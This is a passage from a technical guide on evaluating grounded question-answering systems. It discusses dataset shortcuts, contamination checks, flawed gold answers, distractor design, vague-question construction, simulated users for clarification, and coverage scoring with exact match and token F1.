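The score of 50.1 without the question is surprisingly high. 2WikiMultihopQA has 192,606 questions, many of which its creators composed by rule. One rule, according to *ConRAG* (2026), turns "father of the father" into "paternal grandfather". With so few patterns, a model can probably often guess the question from the paragraphs.

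Yang and colleagues read 100 questions from their development and test sets and judged that 6% needed only one of the two paragraphs. This seems to conflict with the HotpotQA result, but both findings can be right, because a person may need the second paragraph to be sure of an answer that a model can guess from the first.

Trivedi and colleagues also explain why shortcuts matter more as questions get longer. If a model gets each hop right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets all *k* hops right with probability *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. If it can answer the last hop without the earlier ones with probability *r*, that probability stays the same however many hops there are. With *p* = 0.9 and four hops, the model gets every hop right about 66% of the time, so a shortcut that works 70% of the time is better. A good dataset keeps *r* below *p*<sup>*k*</sup>.

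MuSiQue reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. When Trivedi and colleagues reapplied their filter to the finished development set, they found that it would have rejected 21% of the later questions. OTT-QA has a similar problem. Chen and colleagues examined a sample of 100 questions and found that 13% needed only one table or passage.

Neither metric can detect a shortcut, because the answer is correct and the gold grounding supports it. The usual test is to remove one gold passage at a time and ask the question again. If the model still gives the gold answer, it may not need that hop, another passage may contain the same fact, or the model may have learned the answer in training. A run with no passages helps identify the last case.

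Wikipedia often repeats facts. Chen and colleagues found that 9% of OTT-QA questions could be answered from a single text passage and another 18% from two, even though the question writers had intended these questions to require a table. An evaluator that accepts only the marked evidence can count an answer as a hallucination when it correctly uses one of these other passages.

### Answers the model already knows

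HotpotQA, MuSiQue and OTT-QA all use Wikipedia, and their development sets have been public for years. A model may therefore have seen the test questions and answers during training (contamination), or it may already know the facts. Either raises coverage without any improvement in how the model uses its grounding, and neither can be detected from the hallucination rate.

The standard check is to ask each question without any grounding. The models in the table above are small by current standards, so their low scores on this check are weak evidence of how a 2026 model would score. The evaluator needs to repeat the check with the model under test.

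*Mitigating Language Model Hallucination with Interactive Question-Knowledge Alignment* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023), the first version of the MixAlign paper, reports 9.42% coverage when running this check on a GPT-3 model. But the researchers had deliberately made the questions vague, so the model may have learned many of the facts without being able to identify which one the user wanted. For a dataset of vague questions, it makes sense to run the check on the original, complete questions as well.

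A model can also benefit from having seen only parts of a question before. Trivedi and colleagues kept the simple questions, answers and passages in MuSiQue's training set separate from those in its test set. They then built a version with a random split, which let the two sets share these parts. The random split raised F1 from 32.0 to 85.1 for the model that reads one paragraph, and from 3.4 to 69.5 for the model that never sees the question. The careful split prevents overlap only with MuSiQue's own training set. The simple questions came from older public datasets such as SQuAD and Natural Questions, and a current language model has probably seen many of them.

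One response is to drop every question that the model answers correctly without grounding. This leaves harder, more obscure questions, and it also removes some that the model only guessed correctly, especially yes-or-no questions. Results are no longer comparable across models unless the evaluator drops the same questions for all of them. It is usually better to keep all the questions and report coverage separately for those the model could and couldn't answer without grounding.

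A stronger test is to edit the grounding so that answering from memory gives the wrong answer. In the America Open example, the evaluator could change "Golf" to "Polo" in both the Los Angeles row and the gold answer. A model that reads the row will then answer "Polo", while one that relies on memory will answer "Golf". The evaluator has to make the edit consistently across all the supplied material, or the sources will conflict.

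### Wrong, outdated and incomplete gold answers

Yang and colleagues judged 2% of their sample from HotpotQA to be unanswerable. The dataset also uses a copy of Wikipedia from October 2017, so some of its answers are out of date. For example, one question asks which team the most valuable player of a 2015 college basketball tournament plays for. According to the supplied paragraph, the player, Buddy Hield, is with the Sacramento Kings, but he has since left the team.

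Outdated gold answers do little harm if the evaluator keeps the original passages. "Sacramento Kings" is then both the gold answer and the answer the passage supports, and a model that names Hield's current team has failed to use the passage. But if the evaluator replaces the original passages with live search results, a model that answers correctly from the new passages will get a coverage score of 0.

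Human scores give a rough idea of how many gold answers are doubtful. Trivedi and colleagues had three people answer each of 125 MuSiQue questions. The most common of the three answers had an average F1 of 78.0 against the gold answer, while the people's agreement with one another was 84.1. Some of the difference may come from the scoring method, since each person's answer had two others it could match. But the gap still suggests that some gold answers are wrong or badly worded.

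Other gold answers are correct but incomplete. One MuSiQue question asks indirectly when Napoleon occupied Vienna. The gold answer is 1805, but he occupied it again in 1809. Sometimes a correct answer differs from the gold answer only in format. Nakamura and colleagues had to approve "September 1, 2021" by hand because OTT-QA had "9/1/21". MuSiQue reduces this problem by storing aliases, or alternative forms of an answer. *Compositional Self-Improvement* accepts any of them, but the list can still omit a valid form.

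The most efficient way to find these faults is to give the model only the gold grounding and read every answer that fails. Zhang and colleagues did this for 187 examples. The model's coverage was 95.71% and its hallucination rate was 1.61%, not counting replies in which it said it couldn't answer. Three answers contained a hallucination, and two of those had added something true, such as that a title was a movie. With a strong current model, many of the remaining failures are likely to come from faults in the dataset. The evaluator should correct or remove the faulty items before comparing systems, and use the same revised dataset for every system.

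### Questions with no answer in the grounding

Unanswerable questions test whether the model abstains when it should. They work only if the supplied material looks the same as it does for answerable questions. MuSiQue meets this condition because the answerable and unanswerable versions of a question both come with 20 paragraphs. Trivedi and colleagues also give credit only when a model correctly judges both versions. Under this rule, the test-set score of a model that reads one paragraph falls from 35.7 to 2.3, so shortcuts no longer earn it much credit.

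MTRAG doesn't meet the condition in its simplest setting, which supplies only the reference passages. Unanswerable questions have no reference passages, so the model receives none. This became a problem when IBM based a competition on the benchmark at SemEval-2026, a series of shared tasks in language processing. According to IBM's *MTRAGEval* page, the organizers withheld the labels that mark questions as unanswerable. But Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues (2026), in *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, found that all 97 unanswerable questions in the 507-question test came without passages. A system could get a perfect score on them by replying "I don't have an answer" whenever it received no passages.

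Bondarenko and colleagues' own system did this, and it came first among 26 teams. It combined answers from seven models, and they argue that the combination was also better without the shortcut. But on answerable questions it beat their best single model by only 0.785 to 0.782, which is too small a margin to show much about the system's ability to use its grounding.

They recommend adding irrelevant passages to unanswerable questions. An evaluator can find these passages by running a search for each question and checking that none of the results contains the answer. If a dataset has no unanswerable questions, the evaluator can create some using MuSiQue's method. The evaluator needs to report results on unanswerable questions separately, because the correct response is to abstain and there is no gold answer to cover.

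### How many irrelevant groundings to supply

The number and source of irrelevant passages or rows both matter. Trivedi and colleagues tested both by building four versions of MuSiQue, with irrelevant paragraphs taken either from all of Wikipedia or from the gold paragraphs of other questions. The table shows the F1 scores of a model given every paragraph for each question.

| Total paragraphs | Irrelevant ones from all of Wikipedia | Irrelevant ones from other questions' gold paragraphs |
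|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57.2 | 54.1 |
| 20 | 50.3 | 42.3 |

Doubling the number of paragraphs lowered the score by about 7 points when the irrelevant ones came from all of Wikipedia, and by about 12 when they were gold paragraphs from other questions. The second kind is harder because it is the same kind of text as the question's own gold paragraphs. Without seeing the question, a model could identify the gold paragraphs fairly well when the others came from all of Wikipedia, with an F1 of 66.4, but its F1 fell to 0 when the others were gold paragraphs from other questions. An evaluator who adds irrelevant grounding should therefore take it from the same pool as the gold grounding and match its length and style.

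For multi-hop questions, the irrelevant grounding should include passages that resemble the relevant passage for each hop. HotpotQA uses the question as the search query, so the results tend to resemble the passage for the first hop. In the Mother Love Bone example, the question doesn't mention Malfunkshun, so searching with the question may not return other bands with a similar history. MuSiQue removes the intermediate answers from the simple questions, then joins all the questions into one search query.

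For table rows, good candidates contain the values mentioned in the question but have a different answer, as the New York row does. Tables about similar subjects can also work. Chen and colleagues mention a Wikipedia page about people from RMIT University with more than ten tables so alike that their search system often chose the wrong one.

Each added passage needs a check that it is irrelevant. Kirouane and Petrocheilos excluded passages that contained the answer, and for multi-hop questions it makes sense to check for the intermediate answers too. Someone should read any passage that mentions an intermediate answer, though the mention isn't always a problem.

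The best approach is to test the same questions with several different numbers of distractors. Zhang and colleagues started with no irrelevant rows and then added more, which separates the model's ability to read the gold row from its ability to find it. Their main comparison used the top five search results. Katsis and colleagues also chose five passages, because results were considerably better than with three and the total was still manageable. In one setting, they kept all the reference passages and filled the remaining places with search results. They limited this setting to the 426 tasks with no more than two reference passages, so that at least three of the five passages came from the search.

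A reasonable design has a level with only the gold grounding, a level that matches the number of passages in the real product, and one well above that. Each level should keep the irrelevant items from the level below and add new ones, so that a change in the score can't come from a different selection of irrelevant items. The order should be random, or a model could learn that the gold grounding comes first. Fixing the number of irrelevant items is also better than fixing the total. MuSiQue always has 20 paragraphs per question, so a two-hop question has 18 irrelevant ones and a four-hop question has 16.

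### Comparison of the datasets

For an evaluation that reports both metrics, MuSiQue is the best starting point for text, and HybriDialogue is the best match for table rows. The benchmarks with long replies are more useful for measuring hallucination in realistic conversations.

| Dataset | Gold answer | Marked evidence | Dialogue | Unanswerable items | Known faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Short phrase, or yes/no | Sentences in two paragraphs | No | Only by accident, about 2% | Many one-paragraph shortcuts; facts from 2017 |
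| MuSiQue | Short phrase with aliases | One paragraph per hop | No | One counterpart for each question | Some doubtful gold answers; 5 of 50 answerability labels disputed |
| OTT-QA | Short phrase | Estimated location of the answer, about 15% wrong | No | No separate set | 13% single-hop; often more than one route to the answer |
| HybriDialogue | Sentence, about 13 words | Paragraph, table, rows or cell for each turn | Yes, 4–6 turns | No separate set | Small test set; some final answers differ from OTT-QA's |
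| Wizard of Wikipedia | Free-form reply | One sentence | Yes | No separate set | Most replies contain unsupported material |
| FaithDial | Short free-form reply | Knowledge passage | Yes | Yes | Many valid replies, so coverage means little |
| MTRAG | Long reply, about 97 words | Passages | Yes, 7.7 turns on average | Yes | Empty input reveals unanswerable questions; replies too long for strict coverage |
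| MTRAG-UN | Free-form reply, sometimes a clarifying question | Passages | Yes, 8 turns on average | Yes, and underspecified questions | English only; small group of annotators |

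## Write vague questions and simulate the user

Most benchmark questions, including those in OTT-QA, are deliberately written to contain every detail needed to find the answer. People who use a question-answering product rarely include all these details, because they usually haven't seen the documents or tables behind it and don't know which details would distinguish the answer they want from similar ones.

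Real searches are often open to more than one reading. AmbigQA is a set of questions that people typed into Google, together with all the answers that annotators could find on Wikipedia. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) report in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* that 47.3% of the questions in AmbigQA's training set and 58.5% of those in its development set have more than one answer. One such question is who the female singer on "Gimme Shelter" is. Merry Clayton sang on the recording, and Lisa Fischer sang it on tour.

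The evaluator needs vague questions with gold answers, and someone to reply when the system asks what the user meant. *CLAM* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2022) uses a language model as the user because human volunteers are expensive, their replies vary from one run to the next, and a study with people may need ethics approval. MixAlign's user simulator follows CLAM's.

### Make a precise question vague

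The simplest method is to remove one detail from a question and keep the original as a record of what was removed. Kuhn and colleagues used hand-written rules to do this for 200 trivia questions, and called the pairs Ambiguous TriviaQA. Sometimes they replaced a name with a pronoun, so that "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" became "Where in England was she born?" Other times they used a broader term, so that a question about Europe's largest silk producer became one about Europe's largest producer. Each vague question needs only one piece of information to become precise again.

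Ambiguous TriviaQA has no passages or tables, so evaluators have to add them to score hallucination. Few people would open a conversation by asking where "she" was born, as its pronoun questions do. These questions are also easy to recognize as incomplete, so a system that handles them well may still miss the problem with "America Open".

The questions in FuzzyQA, the dataset Zhang and colleagues made for MixAlign, stay grounded. For the first version, they had ChatGPT shorten questions from HybriDialogue and MuSiQue. For the later version, they started with 1,173 OTT-QA questions about tables and prompted GPT-4 to drop "attributes and conditions such as time and place" and make sure the answer stayed the same.

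That last instruction is hard to follow. The question in the prompt is which team in the Southern Region of the 2010 Regional League Division 2 plays at the stadium with the largest capacity. Without the year and the league, it becomes which team plays at the largest stadium, and the answer changes if the table includes a bigger stadium from another division. Zhang and colleagues report no human check of whether the original answers were still correct for the shortened questions.

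The wording of the instruction also leaves the goal unclear. If a shortened question still has only one possible answer, the system has no reason to ask for clarification. A more exact requirement uses the set of answers that fit a question. Let *q* be the vague question, *c* the condition removed from it, and *G* the supplied grounding, and let *A*(*q*, *G*) be all the answers to *q* that *G* allows. The item is usable if:

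- *A*(*q*, *G*) contains the gold answer and at least one other answer, and
- *A*(*q* + *c*, *G*) contains only the gold answer.

The America Open question meets both requirements. The two rows allow "golf" and "tennis", and adding "in Los Angeles" leaves only "golf". The stadium question can fail the first requirement, because the gold answer may not fit the shortened question. The same can happen with any question that ranks or counts, since removing a condition changes the group being ranked or counted. It is safer to keep the conditions in these questions and make another part vague, such as a name.

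Both requirements depend on the grounding as well as the wording. If the model receives only the Los Angeles row, the America Open question has one answer. Shortening the MuSiQue question about Billy Giles to "What currency is used where Giles died?" makes it vague only if another passage describes a different Giles who died somewhere with a different currency. The evaluator should therefore shorten the question first, then search with the vague version to find the irrelevant grounding.

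Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) avoid much of the risk in *ODUTQA-MDC* by using templates. They generated 25,105 questions about 209 Chinese tables of property sales, land auctions and developers' finances. Each template pairs a question with a database query that computes the answer. They made each question vague and left its query unchanged, so the gold answer is always the answer to the original question.

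Wang and colleagues made the questions vague in several ways. A question about a development's share of green space became "how is the environment?" In other questions, they removed the city or district, added a typing error, or named a district that isn't in the stated city. They also had a language model shorten the names of housing projects, as a local might. For each change, they stored the correct value for the simulator to use later. Almost half of the questions (12,118) combine more than one kind of fault.

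They then had a language model rewrite the questions in more natural language, which could have put the missing details back. To prevent this, the prompt listed forbidden words, and a program searched each rewritten question for them. Human reviewers read 200 of the results and found none that restored the missing details. The main drawback of this method is limited variety, because all 25,105 questions come from one industry and 76 original templates.

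A third approach starts from a list of everything the user wants. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, used it to train an assistant that writes prompts for an image generator. They split a long image description into separate details, hid a random number of them, and had a model write a short request from the rest. They could then measure the share of hidden details the assistant recovered by asking. An evaluator can do the same with a factual question by listing its conditions, hiding one or two, and having a model write a natural question from the rest.

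### Label the kind of vagueness

Zhang and colleagues distinguish four kinds of mismatch between a question and a table. The examples come from the prompt they use to explain the categories to GPT-4.

| Kind of mismatch | What causes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | A term could match several columns or values | "Paris" could be in France or in Texas |
| Contextual | The user leaves out a condition | The 15th most populous US city, with no year given |
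| Structural | The user states a condition that the table doesn't record | "Find me an American writer", with no column for nationality |
| Logical | One condition contains another question | A movie directed by "the singer who has won a Grammy" |

A question can have more than one mismatch. "America Open" is a semantic mismatch with the table's "U.S. Open", and the missing city is a contextual one.

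Dropping conditions mainly creates contextual mismatches, so most of the other kinds in FuzzyQA must come from the original questions. When Zhang and colleagues also ran their experiment on those originals, coverage and hallucination both improved by about 5%, a much smaller effect than the irrelevant rows had. To make the wording of the questions the main difficulty, an evaluator needs to do more than drop a year or a place.

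The labels matter because a clarifying question doesn't help equally with every kind of mismatch. If a table has no nationality column, confirming that the writer is American doesn't help the system choose a row. The system has to ask about something the table records, such as the title of a book. MixAlign also had its lowest coverage on structural mismatches, at 62.2%, and its highest on logical mismatches, at 72.5%.

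Questions from real users need a different kind of cleaning. Baan and colleagues found several faults in AmbigQA, most of which arise because the annotators worked out possible readings from Wikipedia and couldn't ask the original searchers what they meant:

- **Readings that one reply could cover.** For the question about the *Smallville* episode in which Jonathan dies, one gold answer is the title and another is the episode number.
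- **Readings that few people would intend.** One question about the population of Venice has its population density as a second answer.
- **Missing readings.** The only stored answer to the question of which channel shows the series *FBI* is CBS, but the answer depends on the country.
- **Answers that change over time.** The "current" chairman of the African Union Commission has a different gold answer for each term of office.

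The first fault especially harms coverage, because a model that replies with the correct title scores 0 if the chosen gold answer is the episode number.

### Use the same question for different users

A vague question can produce several test items if each reading gets its own simulated user. Baan and colleagues do this with AmbigQA, where one user who asks about "Gimme Shelter" is looking for Merry Clayton and another for Lisa Fischer. For the America Open question, the evaluator could add a second user who means the New York event, with "Tennis" as the gold answer, and keep the wording and the rows the same. A model that always guesses golf then gets only one of the two items right, no matter how much it has memorized about the tournament.

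This effect can be large. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the AmbigQA questions without asking the user anything, 75.6% of its answers were correct for at least one reading, but only 59.1% were correct for the reading that Baan and colleagues had picked at random. So 16.5% of its answers were correct only for a reading the user hadn't meant.

An evaluator who splits the data into training and test sets should keep all readings of a question in the same set. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions that lists the condition behind each reading. They split it by question so that no test question could appear in training with a different condition.

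The test also needs precise questions, or a system that always asks for clarification will look ideal. Kuhn and colleagues included a vague and a precise version of each trivia question. If a system asked for clarification of a precise question, they gave its correct answer 0.8 points instead of 1. This lowered the score of a system that always asks from 53.5% to 48.3%. CLAM, which first judges whether a question is ambiguous, fell only from 54.8% to 54.4%. They describe the value of 0.8 as arbitrary, although CLAM stayed ahead with every value they tried from 0.5 to 1. In an evaluation that reports coverage, it is clearer to leave the score unchanged and separately report the share of precise questions on which the system asked for clarification.

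### Set up the simulator

The exchange for one test item works as follows:

1. The system receives the America Open question and both table rows, and it asks which city the event was in.
2. The evaluator's program sends the simulator a prompt with the original question, the clarifying question and some private information about what the user wants.
3. The simulator replies "Los Angeles".
4. The program adds the clarifying question and the reply to the conversation and returns it to the system.
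5. The system answers or asks another question, up to a limit that the evaluator has set.

A limit of one or two clarifying questions is enough when the user's question lacks only one detail. When MixAlign asked for clarification, it asked between 1.08 and 1.19 questions on average and never more than four. User questions with several faults, such as those in *ODUTQA-MDC*, need a higher limit.

The most important choice in the second step is what private information to give the simulator. Kuhn and colleagues give it the precise version of the question. Zhang and colleagues give it the gold row without the answer column (the sport, for the America Open). They tell GPT-4 in the prompt that it is the user who asked the question and that it should answer the clarifying question precisely and add nothing else.

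A precise question is close to what a real user would have in mind, but it doesn't help the simulator answer questions about anything else. A table row lets the simulator answer questions about any column, including ones a real user would know nothing about. For example, someone who saw a tournament on television may remember that it was in Los Angeles but not the year. A sensible compromise for tables is to give the simulator the missing condition and only the columns that someone asking the question could plausibly know.

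The simulator may still be able to produce the answer after the answer column is removed. Suppose the table also had a column for the winning score, with the entry "10 under par". The simulator could then reveal that the sport is golf. It may also have learned the answer in training, since Los Angeles did host the golf tournament in 2023. The evaluator can check for both problems by giving the simulator its private information and asking it the original question. If it often produces the gold answer, the prompt needs a stronger instruction or less information.

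The evaluator also has to decide when the conversation ends. In one experiment, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the simulated user reject an answer and correct it. This resembles real conversations, but it makes coverage hard to interpret when there are few candidate answers. If the user rejects "tennis", the system can choose "golf" by elimination. An evaluator who allows corrections should therefore score the first answer as well as the last.

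### Check the simulator's replies

A simulator's reply can be true without clarifying anything. Kuhn and colleagues read a sample of 100 conversations from each of three datasets and counted how often the simulator clarified correctly. They tested two GPT-3 models from OpenAI, both now retired. CLAQUA is an earlier dataset of ambiguous questions, with separate parts for single questions and conversations.

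| Dataset | What the user has to clarify | Correct replies, text-davinci-002 | Correct replies, davinci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous TriviaQA | Who or what a vague word refers to | 98.8% | 98% |
| CLAQUA, single questions | Which of two things with the same name | 67.7% | 76% |
| CLAQUA, conversations | Which earlier topic the question refers to | 98.7% | 67% |

The figures of 98.8% and 67.7% correspond to 83 of 84 and 67 of 99. The system asked a correct clarifying question in 84 and 99 of those conversations, so Kuhn and colleagues probably left out the replies to bad questions.

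The score on single CLAQUA questions is low because the simulator sometimes gave information that applied to both of the things with the same name. For example, "the one in the United States" would not distinguish between the two tournaments called the U.S. Open. A current model probably makes this mistake less often, but it is worth checking that each reply fits only one candidate. The two columns also show that the results of checking one simulator don't apply to another. On the CLAQUA conversations, the older model was correct about two-thirds of the time, while its successor was almost always correct.

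### Measure whether the clarifying questions are acceptable

The system can also waste the exchange by asking a bad question. Zhang and colleagues compared MixAlign with two simpler methods on a question about the campaign notes of a 2012 Democratic candidate born on May 23, 1958. Direct-Ask, which is given only the user's question, asked what information the user wanted about the candidate, so the user would have to repeat the request. Knowledge-Ask, which is also given the table rows, asked which candidate was born on that date, so the user would have to identify the candidate. MixAlign asked whether the user meant Keith Judd.

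Their acceptance metric is 1 if the clarifying question avoids these faults and 0 otherwise. A program checks the simulator's reply and rejects the clarifying question if the reply contains an answer to the user's question or to one of its sub-questions, or a phrase such as "I don't know" or "sorry". Averaged over different numbers of irrelevant rows, the acceptance rate was 36% for Direct-Ask, 28% for Knowledge-Ask and 100% for MixAlign.

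The perfect score is partly due to the test's design. MixAlign builds its questions from the table's columns and values, and the simulator's prompt lists the columns and values of the gold row, so the simulator can answer almost any question MixAlign generates. A real user who describes a candidate by date of birth may well not recognize the name Keith Judd. The rule is also sensitive to small differences in wording. The reply "Yes" passes, but "Yes, Keith Judd" could fail because the name answers a sub-question.

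Acceptance also doesn't show whether the reply helped. A system could ask which year the America Open took place, and the simulator would answer "2023". The question would be acceptable, but both rows are from 2023, so two candidates would remain. Asking for the city would leave only one. The number of candidates that remain after the reply is therefore a more informative measure. For table data, a program can count the matching rows.

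### Look for leaked answers

If the simulator reveals the gold answer, the system only has to repeat it. This raises coverage, and it can also lower the hallucination rate if the judge treats the user's replies as support.

Baan and colleagues measured how often Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as the simulator, gave away the answer. They gave it the precise version of each ambiguous question. When a question had only one reading, they gave it the reference answer with instructions not to reveal it. On average, 1.7% of the simulator's replies contained the reference answer, but more than half of these only repeated an answer already in the clarifying question. True leaks made up 0.7% of replies. They occurred in only 1.9% of the conversations where clarification turned a wrong answer into a correct one, so they had little effect on the results.

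A search for the gold answer's words can miss leaks, such as the hint "the one with clubs and holes". It can also raise false alarms. When the gold answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes", the search flags every simulated reply of "yes". Someone needs to read the flagged replies and a sample of the others.

Answers that first appear in a clarifying question are worth counting separately, because the system can get credit for an answer that the simulated user chose. For example, a system could respond to the America Open question by asking, "Do you mean tennis or golf?" If the simulator chooses "golf", the user has answered the original question, but the system gets credit for coverage. To prevent this, the evaluator can tell the simulator to say "I don't know" whenever a clarifying question asks for the answer itself. The program can also compare each clarifying question with the list of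 candidate answers before passing it to the simulator.

### Decide which questions get a reply

A very cooperative simulator can reward a bad clarifying question by volunteering the missing detail. If the system asks "Can you tell me more?" and the simulator replies "I mean the one in Los Angeles", the system gets the right information without working out what was missing. Many evaluators therefore use a gate, a rule that withholds the information unless the question is good enough.

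Baan and colleagues use a fairly loose gate. Their simulator replies "I don't know" if a question is impossible to answer or unhelpful, which happened about 5% of the time. Even this rule was sometimes too strict. One user asked what the dog in *Midsomer Murders* is called, but according to the private information, the user wanted the breed. The system asked which of the two detectives named Barnaby the user meant, because they had different dogs. The simulator treated the choice of detective as irrelevant to the breed and replied "I don't know". Baan and colleagues point out that a real user might have explained that they wanted the breed.

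Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, use a much stricter gate. They tested models on PACIFIC, a set of conversations about financial reports that stores a clarifying question and the user's reply for each ambiguous request. Their simulator, GPT-4o, gives the stored reply if the system's question means roughly the same as the stored one, and otherwise returns "irrelevant".

This makes the replies consistent, but it penalizes sensible questions that the dataset's writers didn't think of. In one PACIFIC conversation, the user asks for the percentage change in net sales "in that period", and the stored clarifying question is which product category the user means. A system that first asks which years the user means would probably get "irrelevant", even though a person would readily answer. The simulator's prompt also contains the final gold answer, which it doesn't need to compare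 two questions. Leaving it out would remove one possible source of leaks.

A strict gate can also make the results harder to explain. Su and Healey trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which then asked for clarification on 68% of ambiguous requests. When it asked, its final answer was correct only 28% of the time, compared with 38% for precise requests that it answered directly. Su and Healey conclude that the model's main weakness is using the user's reply. But they count any clarifying question as the right action, even one about the wrong detail, which gets no useful reply. Reporting how often the simulator returned "irrelevant" would separate these failures from those in which the model had the right information and misused it.

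Wang and colleagues use ordinary code to decide whether to release the stored value. The system has to label the fault in the question, for example as a missing city, and the program releases the value only if the label is correct. This makes the decision reproducible, but the program can't process clarifying questions in free text, so it works only with systems that produce such labels.

| Simulator | Private information | Response to a poor clarifying question |
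|---|---|---|
| Kuhn and colleagues | Precise version of the question | No special rule |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gold row without the answer column | Replies as usual; a program checks the reply for acceptability |
| Baan and colleagues | Precise question, or the gold answer if there is only one reading | "I don't know" |
| Nguyen-Hien and colleagues | The condition behind the user's reading | Dismisses questions that the condition can't answer |
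| Wang and colleagues | Correct value for each fault | Releases nothing unless the system's label is correct |
| Su and Healey | Stored clarifying question, reply and gold answer | "irrelevant" |

A loose gate is usually better for evaluating coverage and hallucination. The simulator should answer any specific question it can from its private information, but decline requests for "more details" or for the answer itself. The program should record every refusal so the evaluator can see whether a low score comes from poor questions or from the gate.

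### Compare simulated users with people

The wording of a reply can change a system's score even when the fact in it stays the same. Wang and colleagues tested this by running their simulator in two modes. In the fixed mode, it always used a standard sentence such as "The correct city is Beijing." In the dynamic mode, a language model rewrote that sentence in a more conversational style, and a program checked that the rewrite kept the key word. After five failed attempts, the simulator used the standard sentence. The table shows how often each system's database query returned exactly the right result in each mode.

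| Model | Fixed wording | Conversational wording |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 63.9% | 59.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.4% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 54.1% | 49.6% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 41.5% | 53.2% |
| GLM 4 | 32.5% | 44.6% |

With conversational replies, two models improved by about 12 percentage points, two others got worse by 4 or 5, and Doubao moved ahead of Qwen3 30B. Wang and colleagues attribute the differences to how well each model handles varied language and to randomness in the generated text. A ranking based on one style of reply may not hold for another, and small differences between systems are weak evidence without repeated runs.

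People also behave differently from simulators. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user never makes irrelevant remarks or changes its goal. Real users can do both, and they can misread a question, lose patience or not know the detail that the system asks for. The simulator is therefore too helpful, and coverage after clarification may be higher in the test than in use. Coverage can also be lower in the test, because a person often corrects a misunderstanding that a tightly instructed simulator ignores, as in the *Midsomer Murders* example.

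An evaluator can test some of this by changing the simulator's behavior. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues added an inattentive user and found that their system still worked well. Pranav M R and colleagues trained their assistant with simulated users whose patience varied, so it had to ask its most useful questions early. For factual questions, the evaluator also needs to simulate a user who truthfully answers "I don't know" to a reasonable question. A good system should then ask about a different detail or list the possible answers.

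Direct comparisons with people give limited but encouraging evidence. In 72 of 89 cases (81%), Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' simulator agreed with human annotators on whether a user would accept an answer. This tests the simulator's judgment of answers, which matters if users can correct the system, but not its replies to clarifying questions.

Pranav M R and colleagues trained an assistant only on simulated users, then tested it with 76 people in 456 sessions. It helped people match a reference image more closely than the untrained version did, and with fewer questions, so skills learned with a simulator can transfer to people. But this task was easier for users in one respect, because they had a particular image to describe, whereas a person with a factual question often can't supply the detail that would identify the right row or passage.

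### Audit the questions and the simulator

A short audit before the main run can catch most of these problems. About 100 test items are enough for the steps that require reading, as long as they include every kind of vagueness in the dataset.

1. **Answers to the vague question.** Have someone list every answer that the grounding allows, first for the vague question and then with the missing condition restored. Keep the item if the first list has at least two answers, including the gold answer, and the second has only the gold answer.
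2. **The simulator's knowledge.** Ask the simulator the original question directly. Revise the prompt if it gives the gold answer.
3. **Leaks.** Search all the replies for the gold answer and its aliases, and count separately the cases where the clarifying question already contained it. A sample is too small for this step. With a true leak rate of 0.7%, a sample of 100 replies has about an even chance of containing no leaks at all.
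4. **Correctness of the replies.** Check that each reply agrees with the private information and fits only one of the candidates.
5. **Refusals.** Read the clarifying questions that the simulator declined to answer, and count those that a person would have answered.
6. **Unnecessary questions.** Count how often each system asks for clarification when the question is already precise.
7. **Sensitivity to the simulator.** Run the same items with a second simulator model and with differently worded replies. If the order of the systems changes, report the results for each version.
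8. **Human replies.** Show people the vague question, a description of what they are supposed to want, and the system's clarifying question. Run the system again with their replies and compare its coverage with the simulated run. The description shouldn't include details that a real user wouldn't know.
9. **Records.** Save the prompts, the exact model version and every reply. Kuhn and colleagues note that it can be hard to confirm whether a company still serves the same version of a model, so someone who repeats the test later may need the saved replies to explain a different result.

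## Score coverage of the gold answer

The definition of coverage fits in one line. Let V(*g*) be the set of values in the gold answer, and V(*a*) the set of values that the model's answer gives in reply to the question. Then:

coverage = 1 if V(*g*) ⊆ V(*a*), and 0 otherwise.

Zhang and colleagues used this form in the first version of their metric. They extracted attribute values from each answer and checked whether all the gold values were among them. For the America Open question, V(*g*) is {golf}. The answer "Golf, held in New York" gives {golf, New York}, so its coverage is 1 even though the city is wrong. Extra values don't lower coverage because the hallucination metric accounts for them.

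Working out V(*a*) is the hard part. "Not golf; it is tennis" names two sports but gives only tennis as the answer, so a program that collects every sport it finds will wrongly include golf. The methods below range from text comparison, which is free, to a judge with retrieved evidence, which costs about a third of a US cent per answer.

### Compare the words

*Exact match* takes the least computation. A program puts the gold answer and the response in lower case, removes punctuation and articles, and gives a score of 1 if the results are identical and 0 otherwise. This method almost never accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects any answer written as a sentence. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks where the band One Direction is from. The gold answer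 is "London, England", and the response "One Direction are from London, England" scores 0.

The strictness of exact match can reverse a comparison between systems. Adlakha and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with FiD, a system trained to answer in each dataset's short style. On Natural Questions, a set of Google searches with answers from Wikipedia, GPT-3.5 scored 1.3% by exact match and FiD scored 46.6%. By recall, the share of the gold answer's words that appear in the response, GPT-3.5 scored 58.6% and FiD scored 54.5%.

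*Token F1* is the word-overlap score that Trivedi and colleagues used for MuSiQue, here on a scale from 0 to 1. It combines recall (*R*) with precision (*P*), the share of the response's words that appear in the gold answer:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

In the One Direction example, *R* is 1 and *P* is 2/6, so F1 is 0.5. The score falls as the answer gets longer, whatever the extra words mean. If the gold answer is "golf", the five-word answers "Golf, first held in 1895" and "Not golf; it is tennis" both score 0.33. The hedge "Tennis or golf" scores 0.5. In a sample of 900 responses, Adlakha and colleagues found 296 that people had judged correct but that had an F1 of 0.3 or less. More than half of these (56%) scored badly just because they were more elaborate than the gold answer.

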